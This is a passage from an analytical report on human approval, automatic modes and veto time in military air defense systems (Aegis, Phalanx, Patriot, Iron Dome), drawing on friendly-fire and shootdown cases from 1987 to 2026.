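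The Phalanx training manual lists two modes for use against aircraft and missiles, automatic and manual, and the crew can control the gun from a local or a remote panel. Mistakes can happen under manual control. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane after the ship's gunnery officer ordered the shot. The later Block 1B version added a thermal camera and control stations that let operators see and identify a target before firing. Its maker, Raytheon, says these stations are for use at sea against helicopters and fast boats. Early Block 1B guns reportedly needed an operator to point them at small boats. Operators therefore have more to do against boats than against missiles, which are much faster.

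Public descriptions of Phalanx differ more over the word "supervision" than over what the gun does. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the British Parliament that in automatic mode Phalanx can engage missiles "without immediate human supervision". In an American description that Watts and Bode quote, the gun also engages automatically but provides for manual override. Watts seems to use "supervision" to mean checking each shot. Policy writers use it to mean that an operator is watching and can stop the gun, which doesn't require checking each shot.

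The best-known recent use of Phalanx was on January 30, 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile at close range. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced the shootdown without mentioning a gun. Four US officials told CNN, in *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, that it was the first use of Phalanx in the campaign and that earlier intercepts had taken place eight or more miles away. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* notes that the British destroyer HMS Diamond had used its guns against a Houthi weapon three weeks earlier.

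The missile's closeness does not by itself mean that the gun reacted late, because a gun following the published cycle can open fire at two miles and hit the missile inside one mile. It is unclear why nothing stopped the missile between eight miles and two, a distance it would cover in about 32 seconds at 300 m/s. A defense official declined to explain this to Ziezulewicz and rejected the suggestion that the Houthis' attacks had become more sophisticated. It is also unclear from the reports whether the gun was in automatic mode. If it was, the crew's most important decision about that shot was their earlier decision to leave the mode on.

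### Patriot

Patriot began as an anti-aircraft weapon, which the US Army fielded in January 1984. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's modes in detail. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the system in the late 1970s. The account is partly a personal history by a critic whose warnings the Army had ignored, but it draws on direct knowledge of the system.

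In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system engages unless an operator vetoes it. Operators can abort an interceptor in flight in both modes. They work in a control station, the only crewed part of a battery. The computer checks a track's speed and altitude and, for an aircraft, its radio transponder signal. If the track matches the profile of an enemy aircraft or missile, the screen shows it as hostile, according to a journalist whom Montgomery quotes.

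An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode derived from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's planners could tolerate mistakes because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot operates lower, among friendly jets and airliners, where the computer is more likely to misidentify a track. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is mostly "all-or-none", because operators can turn it on or off but have few points at which they can influence a particular engagement. Aegis crews, by contrast, can rewrite rules they dislike.

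Ballistic missiles and aircraft need different treatment partly because ballistic missiles leave much less time to decide. Suppose a battery detects a target 60 km away and wants to destroy it at least 10 km away, with an interceptor that averages 1,000 m/s and a tracking time of ten seconds. The crew would have 180 seconds to decide if the target were an aircraft flying at 250 m/s, but only 13 if it were a ballistic missile at 1,500 m/s. Hawley, who spent years arguing against automatic fire, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step, and that they need more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides.

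The second reason is that aircraft are harder to identify than ballistic missiles. Hawley found the firing logic too "brittle" for aircraft because it could not reliably handle unusual or unclear situations, which operators can handle if they have the time and expertise. Treating the two differently works only if the computer sorts tracks correctly. In 2003, radar interference created a false missile track, and a battery set to engage ballistic missiles automatically destroyed an American F-18.

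A battery can also prevent firing by keeping its launchers on standby while its computer stays in automatic mode. American commanders adopted this arrangement during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because they wanted a second look before each engagement. But an order to ready the launchers then became equivalent to an order to fire, and the officer who gave that order before the F-18 loss had not intended them to fire.

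US practice on Patriot's automatic mode has changed several times. When the Army fielded Patriot, its guidance was not to use the mode, although some officers wanted it as the normal setting. From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. By 2003, the Army was training operators to trust the software. After the friendly-fire losses that year, according to Montgomery, operators were told to avoid the fully automatic modes. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, also withdrew their authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense.

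Similar restrictions still applied in 2017, when Hawley wrote that the Air Force kept engagement authority over every Patriot shot. He thought the rule impractical against ballistic missiles, because a battery often would not have time to ask for permission. In 2019, Montgomery contrasted the Navy's insistence on human approval with an Army doctrine that called for junior soldiers to supervise automatic operation. He based this mainly on the 2003 war, so it may describe an older practice.

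Other descriptions also conflict. Watts and Bode quote the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as saying that only the final launch decision needs a person, and the BBC as saying that Patriot can run automatically while an operator can override it. In the first description a person must approve the launch, while in the second a person can veto it. Each is accurate for one mode and misleading for the other.

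Patriot has been used often since 2003. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have used it against weapons the Houthis fired from Yemen, and American and Qatari crews used it to defend Al Udeid in June 2025. General Caine described a lieutenant with sole responsibility for that base, which seems to conflict with the rule that the Air Force must authorize every shot. The rule may have changed by then, or a higher commander may have given permission in advance, which was possible because Iran had signaled the attack. In either case, the lieutenant would have had authority to act within the 120 seconds without calling anyone.

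### Iron Dome

Israel began developing Iron Dome in 2007 against short-range rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, and the first battery entered service in 2011. By late 2020 Israel had ten batteries, each with three launchers that held 20 interceptors apiece, according to Watts and Bode. That makes 600 interceptors ready to fire. Many of the rockets that armed groups fire at Israel are inaccurate and land in open country, so engaging every one would waste interceptors and empty the launchers sooner.

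The computer avoids this by predicting where each rocket will land. Once the motor has burned out, a rocket follows a nearly fixed arc, and the radar can measure its height h, its upward speed v_y and its horizontal speed v_x. Ignoring air resistance, the time left until it reaches the ground and the horizontal distance it will still cover are:

time left = (v_y + √(v_y² + 2gh)) / g

distance left = v_x × time left

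The real software has to allow for air resistance and for errors in the radar's measurements. A rocket that leaves the ground at 45 degrees and lands 40 km away has to start at about 626 m/s. Because its range grows with the square of its speed, an error of 1 percent in the measured speed moves the predicted landing point by 2 percent, or 800 m, which could put it in a town instead of a field. Longer tracking reduces the error, but by the top of the arc, when the computer has only half the flight left to predict, about 45 of the rocket's 90 seconds in the air have passed. The system has to decide whether to fire while some uncertainty remains, so a cautious designer would have it intercept any rocket that might land in a town.

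Iron Dome's computer then compares the predicted landing zone with the places Israel wants to protect, which people have to mark beforehand as part of activating the system. If the rocket is expected to land outside those places, the system lets it come down, a decision that the other three systems do not make in the same way. If an operator must approve every interceptor launch, that safeguard covers only the rockets that the computer proposes to intercept. A rocket that it wrongly expects to hit a field may reach a house without any operator having approved the decision to let it through. It is unclear from public descriptions whether an operator can order a shot at a rocket that the computer has dismissed.

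The same filter can give the operator time to approve shots that the computer would otherwise have to approve itself. If 20 rockets arrive in one volley and the operator needs five seconds for each, approving 20 shots would take 100 seconds, longer than a rocket takes to fly 40 km. If the computer predicts that 15 will land on open ground, the remaining five approvals take 25 seconds.

Sources disagree on how much of that decision Israel leaves to operators. According to a report that Watts and Bode quote, Israeli defense officials said early in development that they were designing Iron Dome to work with or without a person in the loop, depending on the situation. At that stage they put more effort into the operators' displays than into autonomy. An October 2020 article from the US Department of Defense described Iron Dome as always having a person in the loop, with the computer recommending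 a shot if people or buildings were in danger. Some analysts call the system "fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets", while others call it human-supervised.

The Pentagon's article may describe normal practice and the analysts the system's full capability, but the practical difference can be small. In March 2018, an Iron Dome battery launched interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who was in charge of Israel's air defense, said afterward that the system had been oversensitive and that "we had five seconds to decide". It is unclear whether he meant five seconds to approve the launch or to stop it. In that time, an operator can confirm that the screen shows a threat but can do little to check whether the screen is right.

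Since October 2023, Israel has used Iron Dome against large numbers of rockets from Gaza and Lebanon. If crews can switch modes, they would have the most reason to do so during the heaviest volleys, but Israel does not publish which mode they use or which rank may change it. The US Army has bought two batteries, apparently to evaluate them. Israel has also installed a naval version that can engage targets automatically or semi-automatically.

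### Human decisions across the four systems

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that air defense operators have gradually moved from active control to passive supervision as militaries automated one task after another, leaving them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They base the argument on the 28 systems in their catalogue and on close study of four types that shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. These case studies are good evidence of how supervision fails, but not of how often, because Bode and Watts chose them for their failures.

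The histories of these four systems only partly support the argument that human approval erodes. Phalanx fits it least, because its designers built it to engage missiles automatically from the start. Aegis has had automatic fire available for decades, but the Navy still requires a key and an operator to enable it. Patriot crews did drift toward automatic fire between 1991 and 2003, as predicted, but the US military moved back toward human approval after the losses. Commanders can evidently take decisions back from a machine, but it is harder to know whether operators who can approve shots again also recover the ability to judge them.

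The table shows who makes each decision, as far as public sources allow.

| System | Activation | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | The crew writes doctrine statements; the captain's orders govern the mode | Normally required; not required in the fully automatic setting | The crew can disable the launchers with a key |
| Phalanx | The captain's orders govern the mode; the crew can adjust speed limits | Not required in automatic mode; an operator fires in manual mode | An operator can override automatic fire, with seconds to do so |
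| Patriot | The crew selects the mode and readies the launchers; as of 2017 the Air Force held engagement authority | Required in semi-automatic mode; not required in automatic mode | An operator can halt an engagement or abort an interceptor in flight |
| Iron Dome | People choose the mode and the areas to protect; the rank responsible is not public | Always required, according to the Pentagon; other sources describe an automatic mode without it | An operator can abort in automatic mode; the time may be about five seconds |

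## What has gone wrong, and was it the machine or the people?

Air defense crews have shot down airliners and friendly jets, usually after a person approved the shot, and at least one crew did not fire at two missiles that hit its ship. Outsiders can rarely assign blame with confidence because the military that fired has usually run the inquiry and kept part of the findings secret. The details most often missing include which mode the system was in and how many seconds the crew had.

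### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

For the invasion of Iraq, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. It judged eight of the intercepts successful and the ninth probably so. In the same weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen.

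The first was a British Tornado with a crew of two, returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23. The missile struck at about 17,900 feet, just after the jet had begun its descent. On the Patriot crew's screen, the jet had appeared as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. The Patriot crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and launched. They had about a minute to decide, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry.

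The summary does not specify Patriot's operating mode, though its statement that the crew launched the missile suggests that an operator approved the shot. However, Hawley traces both losses to the Army's habit of running Patriot in automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic". A person probably approved a shot at a target the computer had already labeled hostile.

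The label was wrong because its criteria were broad enough to cover the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a jet descending toward a runway matched them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

IFF should have corrected the mistake, but it failed at both the battery and the aircraft. Coalition aircraft could answer in Mode 1, an unencrypted code, or in Mode 4, an encrypted one. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that gave the crew no warning. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, yet the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any query during the mission. If the fault disabled both modes, loading the Mode 1 codes at the battery would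 not have saved the aircraft, though the board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor.

The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning this isolation rather than automatic fire. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly jet with a broken IFF set.

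The crew's minute was several times longer than the 9 to 15 seconds that destroyer captains described in the Red Sea, but their training discouraged them from using it. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practiced against generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed. The crew had followed the rules of engagement. The board named eight contributing factors, all of which concerned equipment, rules, training or planning rather than disobedience or carelessness at the console.

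Commanders responded to the first loss by keeping the launchers on standby but leaving the computers in automatic mode. On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant for the batteries to prepare, but the first available launcher fired.

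The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the collision killed the pilot. Hawley doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

Hawley doesn't say how much time the crew had. In the earlier worked example, a ballistic missile at 1,500 m/s left a Patriot crew 13 seconds, and the officers here would have believed they were in a similar position. An Army board of inquiry still recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley is not a neutral judge because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But the British board, which investigated the other shootdown, also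 faulted the training.

### Trusting a label that is usually right

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the Patriot incidents. Mode 4 IFF, which identifies friendly aircraft, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not reliably share or match their tracks, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but this war involved nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights.

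Because friendly flights so greatly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, even a very accurate computer could have been wrong about a large share of the tracks it labeled as missiles. Suppose it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and never missed a real one. Over 41,000 flights, it would produce about four false missile tracks alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong, even though it had classified 99.99 percent of the friendly flights correctly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, fewer than one label in 200 would be wrong at the same error rate. Accepting every label would be sensible in that heavier attack but dangerous in the war the crews fought.

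Two of the 11 supposed missiles that Patriot crews fired at were friendly jets. The panel recommended more operator oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

In a third incident in the same war, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Patriot's automatic mode played no part in that decision.

### Two airliners

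The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had better information and more time than the Patriot crews. On July 3, 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, which had data recorded by Aegis showing that the aircraft was climbing steadily and answering IFF queries with a civilian code. But people in the ship's combat information center told Captain Will Rogers that it was descending and speeding up toward them, and one operator reported an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Rogers authorized the shot, so a person approved the engagement whatever setting Aegis was in. Fogarty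 estimated that Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat.

Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and attributed the error to stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data. The crew had reason to expect an air attack, and they interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation. But the system's design also contributed, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An operator had to read successive altitudes from a small display and compare them during a gun battle. Fogarty recommended changing the displays. The finding that Aegis worked as designed is therefore better evidence that the radar and the computer's tracking worked than that the system was well designed.

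Bode and Watts include the Vincennes and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 among their case studies. On January 8, 2020, an Iranian crew shot down Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. The crew was using a Tor, a short-range missile system on a vehicle, and its operator mistook the airliner for an incoming cruise missile.

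Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Revolutionary Guards general who commanded the force responsible, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's civil aviation authority later published a timeline that allowed longer, though still less than a minute between detection and launch. The authority found that the crew had not realigned the radar with north after moving the vehicle, so the directions on the screen were wrong by more than 100 degrees and a departing airliner seemed to be approaching. The operator tried to report the target, got no response from the command center and fired without the required permission.

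The radar was measuring accurately, but from a wrong reference direction that people had given it. Whether to call this a machine failure or a human one is partly a matter of taste, but no automatic mode could have avoided it, because the computer would have used the same wrong directions. Iran was investigating its own forces. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, commissioned a forensic review that found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown but faulted the Iranian account for leaving much unexplained.

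### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before midnight GMT on December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet and fell into the sea. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs these events from the Navy's investigation.

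The Truman had launched its first strikes against the Houthis hours earlier, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected. Commanders then switched some of the strike jets to air defense, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. As the jets returned, people on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two Super Hornets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew concluded they were Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles.

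Several systems that should have prevented the shootdown were not working properly. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, sometimes showing out-of-date replies. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the combat information center had just changed, and the new operators did not know that IFF was faulty. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and that the radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

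A missing IFF reply looks like evidence of an enemy to an operator who believes the equipment works, but means little to one who knows it is broken. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

Press accounts of the investigation do not give the Aegis mode or the seconds available, but they describe the launch as the captain's decision, so a human most likely approved it. After the launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, an officer who could have intervened, did not order a ceasefire. Nobody on the scene vetoed the engagement, although they had far longer to do so than it takes to fire a missile.

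The Navy blamed the captain first. The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available, and "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. They also wrote that action at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser had operated with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

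The Navy's public summary gives the impression that the crew failed with sound equipment, but its officers' remarks to reporters also point to equipment faults. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group, all failings of people and organization. A senior officer told reporters, including one from The War Zone, that the IFF software problem extended beyond cruisers and that the Navy had worked to fix it across the fleet. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct faults in Aegis.

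### Guns that aimed at the wrong thing

In June 1996, an American A-6 attack plane was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at during an exercise west of Hawaii. The crew was under no time pressure. The ship's Phalanx gun locked onto the plane instead of the target and shot it down, and both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire too early, before the plane was out of the gun's reach. The gun and the officer both contributed to the accident, and either a better tracking rule or waiting a few more seconds to fire would have prevented it.

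The same weapon had fired by itself in an earlier accident. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips meant to confuse an incoming missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett was sailing nearby with its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun's radar locked on to the chaff, and the gun fired without needing the crew's approval. The crew had no time to stop it. A few rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

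### When nobody fires

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi pilot fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The crew had been tracking the aircraft and tried to contact it by radio, but they did not expect an attack because Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States. The pilot fired the first missile from roughly 22 nautical miles away, so at 300 m/s it would have taken a little over two minutes to arrive. The crew did not use that time because their radar did not show them the missiles. A lookout saw the first one moments before it struck.

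The crew had left Phalanx in standby, so the gun never started the engagement sequence, which it could have run by itself. Navy investigators blamed the captain and the tactical action officer for not readying the ship's defenses, and the Navy reprimanded both. Automatic mode might have saved the ship, but the gun stood at the stern and the missiles came from ahead, so the ship's superstructure may have blocked its view.

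Defenders of automatic fire can most reasonably cite the Stark, because a crew can also fail by assuming that a threat is friendly, and a system that needs approval will then do nothing. The following year, the Vincennes crew made the opposite error in the same region. Captains in the Gulf knew what had happened to the Stark, and that may have made them readier to fire, although its influence on any one captain is hard to measure.

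In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. The defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base, according to preliminary reports cited in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024). Those reports came out a day after the attack and are weak evidence.

### Friendly fire over Kuwait, 2026

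Early accounts of the largest recent loss leave unclear which weapon was responsible. On March 2, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The term "air defenses" suggests a missile battery on the ground, but two days later The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on three people familiar with the initial accounts, that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired.

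Both accounts can be true, because fighters are part of a country's air defenses. If the newspaper's sources are right, a pilot chose the targets, and the case is not evidence about automatic modes on the ground. The shootdown happened at about seven in the morning in Kuwait, so darkness would not explain the mistake.

Iranian pilots said on state television in June that they had attacked an American base in Kuwait with two F-5 jets, and that their intrusion had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They had an obvious interest in claiming this, though CENTCOM's statement confirms that Iranian aircraft took part in the attack. Neither the American nor the Kuwaiti government appears to have published the findings of an inquiry.

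The same kind of error occurred on December 4, 2026, when an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to the US military's preliminary finding (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The pilot ejected.

### Sorting the cases

The table covers the cases in which a ship or ground unit fired at the wrong object or failed to fire. It leaves out the Kuwaiti and F-16 shootdowns, in which aircraft probably or certainly fired.

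| Failure | Case | Time for the decision | What the computer showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shot with human approval | Iran Air 655, 1988 | About 3 min 40 s | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Misread the data; the captain authorized fire |
| Wrong shot with human approval | US A-6, 1996 exercise | No threat, so no real limit | A lock on the towing plane instead of the target | Ordered fire too early |
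| Wrong shot with human approval (mode not stated) | British Tornado, 2003 | About 1 min | An anti-radiation missile with no IFF reply | Accepted the label and launched |
| Wrong shot with human approval | Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 10 s, or somewhat longer | An aircraft on a false heading | Fired without the required permission |
| Wrong shot, probably with human approval | US F/A-18, 2024 | Not public | Unknown tracks, with IFF faulty | The captain took them for cruise missiles |
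| Wrong shot in an automatic mode | USS Missouri, 1991 | None before the burst | Chaff treated as a target | Left the gun in automatic mode |
| Wrong shot in an automatic mode | US F/A-18, 2003 | Not public; probably seconds | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Readied the launchers without intending to fire |
| Failure to shoot | USS Stark, 1987 | Up to about 2 min | The aircraft, but not its missiles | Left the gun in standby |

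Several of these labels are imprecise. In the Tornado case, a person approved the shot, but the software had largely made the decision. In the 2003 F/A-18 case, the battery fired automatically, but only after an officer's order. Both cases are near the boundary between human approval and automatic fire, so putting them in separate categories would hide how similar they were.

The table only partly supports the claim that human decisions erode because people are too slow. If speed were the only cause, the mistaken shots should cluster in cases where crews had only a few seconds. But the Vincennes crew had minutes, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute that they were trained not to use. Both crews needed a reliable way to identify the track. The 2003 F/A-18 case fits the claim better, because the approval step had become an order whose effect the officer did not foresee. Flight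 752 may also fit better, if the general's figure of ten seconds was accurate.

### The missing denominator

There were four or five wrong shots with human approval and two in automatic mode, but these counts alone don't show which mode is safer, because an error rate also depends on how many times the error could have happened. Comparing the modes would require knowing how many friendly aircraft were in view in each mode and how many were fired at, as well as how many real threats were in view and how many got through.

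Patriot's fratricide rate in 2003 depends on the denominator. Two of its 11 engagements were fratricides, or 18 percent. Measured against 41,000 coalition flights, two losses is about one in 20,000. If each of the 60 batteries could have observed each flight once, there were about 2.5 million chances to make the mistake, and the rate was below one in a million. Each figure is correct for what it measures, but none separates the shots that a person approved from those that the computer fired.

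The sample is also small. If the 11 engagements were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of wrong shots would run from about 2 to 52 percent. They were not random, since they all came from one short war with the same software, training and bad IFF.

Crews also tend to use automatic fire against fast missiles when few friendly aircraft are near, and to require human approval when the sky is crowded. If automatic fire produced one wrong shot in 500 over open sea and human approval produced one in 50 beside an airport, the tenfold difference could come entirely from the location. A fair comparison would require using both modes in similar traffic, and commanders have good reason not to arrange that in combat.

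Near misses would supply many more data points, but most never become public. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, and says that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested software upgrades. No published count exists for either. Some cases come out because another country is involved. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reports that a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two SM-2 missiles at an American drone in February 2024 and missed with both. The public learned that the Gettysburg had targeted a third jet only when the Navy released its investigation, a year after the incident.

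Accident records understate how many errors human approval prevents, because stopping a bad shot leaves no wreckage and prompts no inquiry. They also understate failures to shoot. When a missile gets through, people blame the enemy, and investigators may not ask whether someone could have fired.

Even successful engagements are open to dispute. Army officials and outside critics argued publicly for years about Patriot's results against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the dispute eight years later, comparing two Army studies with an analysis by two MIT scientists. If specialists cannot agree on how many missiles a system hit, they will struggle to calculate what share of its shots were mistakes.

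After the F-16 loss in December 2026, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Anyone compiling incidents from official statements will now have to search for both terms.

Militaries could fill much of this gap with their own records. Aegis recorded enough data in 1988 for Fogarty's team to reconstruct what each operator's screen could have shown. Similar logs from the Red Sea and the Gulf would let the Navy count how often crews used each mode, how many friendly tracks they saw and how many shots they stopped. If the Navy has done this, it has not published the result.

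## Can a supervising operator stop a bad engagement in time?

No military has published how often its operators stop bad shots. Analysts can still estimate how long a veto takes and compare that with the time an automatic mode allows. Experiments offer some evidence on whether people would use that time well.

### How long a veto takes

To stop a bad engagement, an operator has to notice that the system is firing or about to fire, understand that the target is wrong, decide to intervene, and work the right control. The operator has to do all this while the engagement can still be stopped. With a gun, that means before the first shot, because bullets can't be recalled. With Patriot, the operator can still stop the engagement after launch by aborting the interceptor in flight.

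Suppose an alert operator who is already watching the right part of the screen takes three seconds to notice a bad engagement, eight to understand it, two to decide what to do, and two to act, for a total of 15 seconds.

The table compares those 15 seconds with engagements from earlier sections. The Patriot rows assume that a battery detects a target 60 km away, tracks it for ten seconds and fires at once. By then an aircraft at 250 m/s is 57.5 km away, and an interceptor that averages 1,000 m/s meets it 46 seconds after launch. A ballistic missile at 1,500 m/s is 45 km away, and the interceptor meets it 18 seconds after launch.

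| Engagement | Seconds in which a veto works | Left over after a 15-second veto |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome, March 2018 | About 5, if the general meant time for a veto | None |
| Phalanx, target at 850 m/s, from lock-on to first shot | Less than 6 | None |
| Phalanx, target at 300 m/s, from lock-on to first shot | About 16 | About 1 |
| Patriot, ballistic missile | 18 | 3 |
| Patriot, aircraft | 46 | 31 |

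A supervising operator has a real veto only if there is time to tell a bad engagement from a good one. With five seconds, the operator can only stop every shot or none. If the battery fires at several aircraft at once, even 46 seconds is enough to check only three of them, one after another.

An automatic mode does not have to fire at once. If the battery held its fire until the last moment that still allowed an intercept 10 km away, the operator would have 190 seconds to stop a shot at the aircraft and 23 seconds to stop one at the ballistic missile, counting the interceptor's flight. Waiting would gain 144 seconds against the aircraft but only five against the missile. It would give up the chance of a second shot, but the extra time would go to the tracks that are hardest to identify.

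Having time to intervene does not guarantee that an operator will understand the situation. After the Gettysburg fired on the returning jets in 2024, the officer who could have ordered a ceasefire had almost five minutes to do so but did not.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Hawley argues that supervisors will often fail because people are badly suited to watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked researchers how to make crews vigilant at the right time, after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

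Hawley argues that the quiet hours make crews less ready. Staying alert while nothing happens is hard mental work. As the machine keeps being right, operators stop making checks they would otherwise make. Because the computer does the tracking and sorting, operators do not have a detailed picture of the airspace in mind and have to build one when something looks odd, which lengthens the understanding step. If that step took 30 seconds instead of eight, the whole veto would take 37 seconds, and of the engagements in the table, only Patriot's shot at an aircraft would leave enough time.

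Training could shorten that step, but Hawley thinks training is harder to fix than the technology. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut the training and experience level of Patriot crews. After the 2003 shootdowns, it began teaching them to question the computer's labels and added oversight of engagement decisions. Yet by 2017 it had not made training much longer, and its personnel system still moved people out of the control station before they became proficient. Crews had also learned drills by rote, which Hawley thinks made them as brittle as the software in cases that did not fit the drills.

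US policy on such systems had long required "positive human control". Hawley writes that in practice the Army could meet that requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He contrasts Patriot units with air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, whose crews work to stay wary of small errors. To become like them, Patriot units would need changes in careers, training time and habits of command, none of which a software upgrade requires.

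One strength of Hawley's evidence is that the written warning about automatic mode dates from 1992, 11 years before the Patriot events of 2003, so it is not an explanation after the fact. The warning was a draft paper that drew on existing research about people and automation. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later said the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

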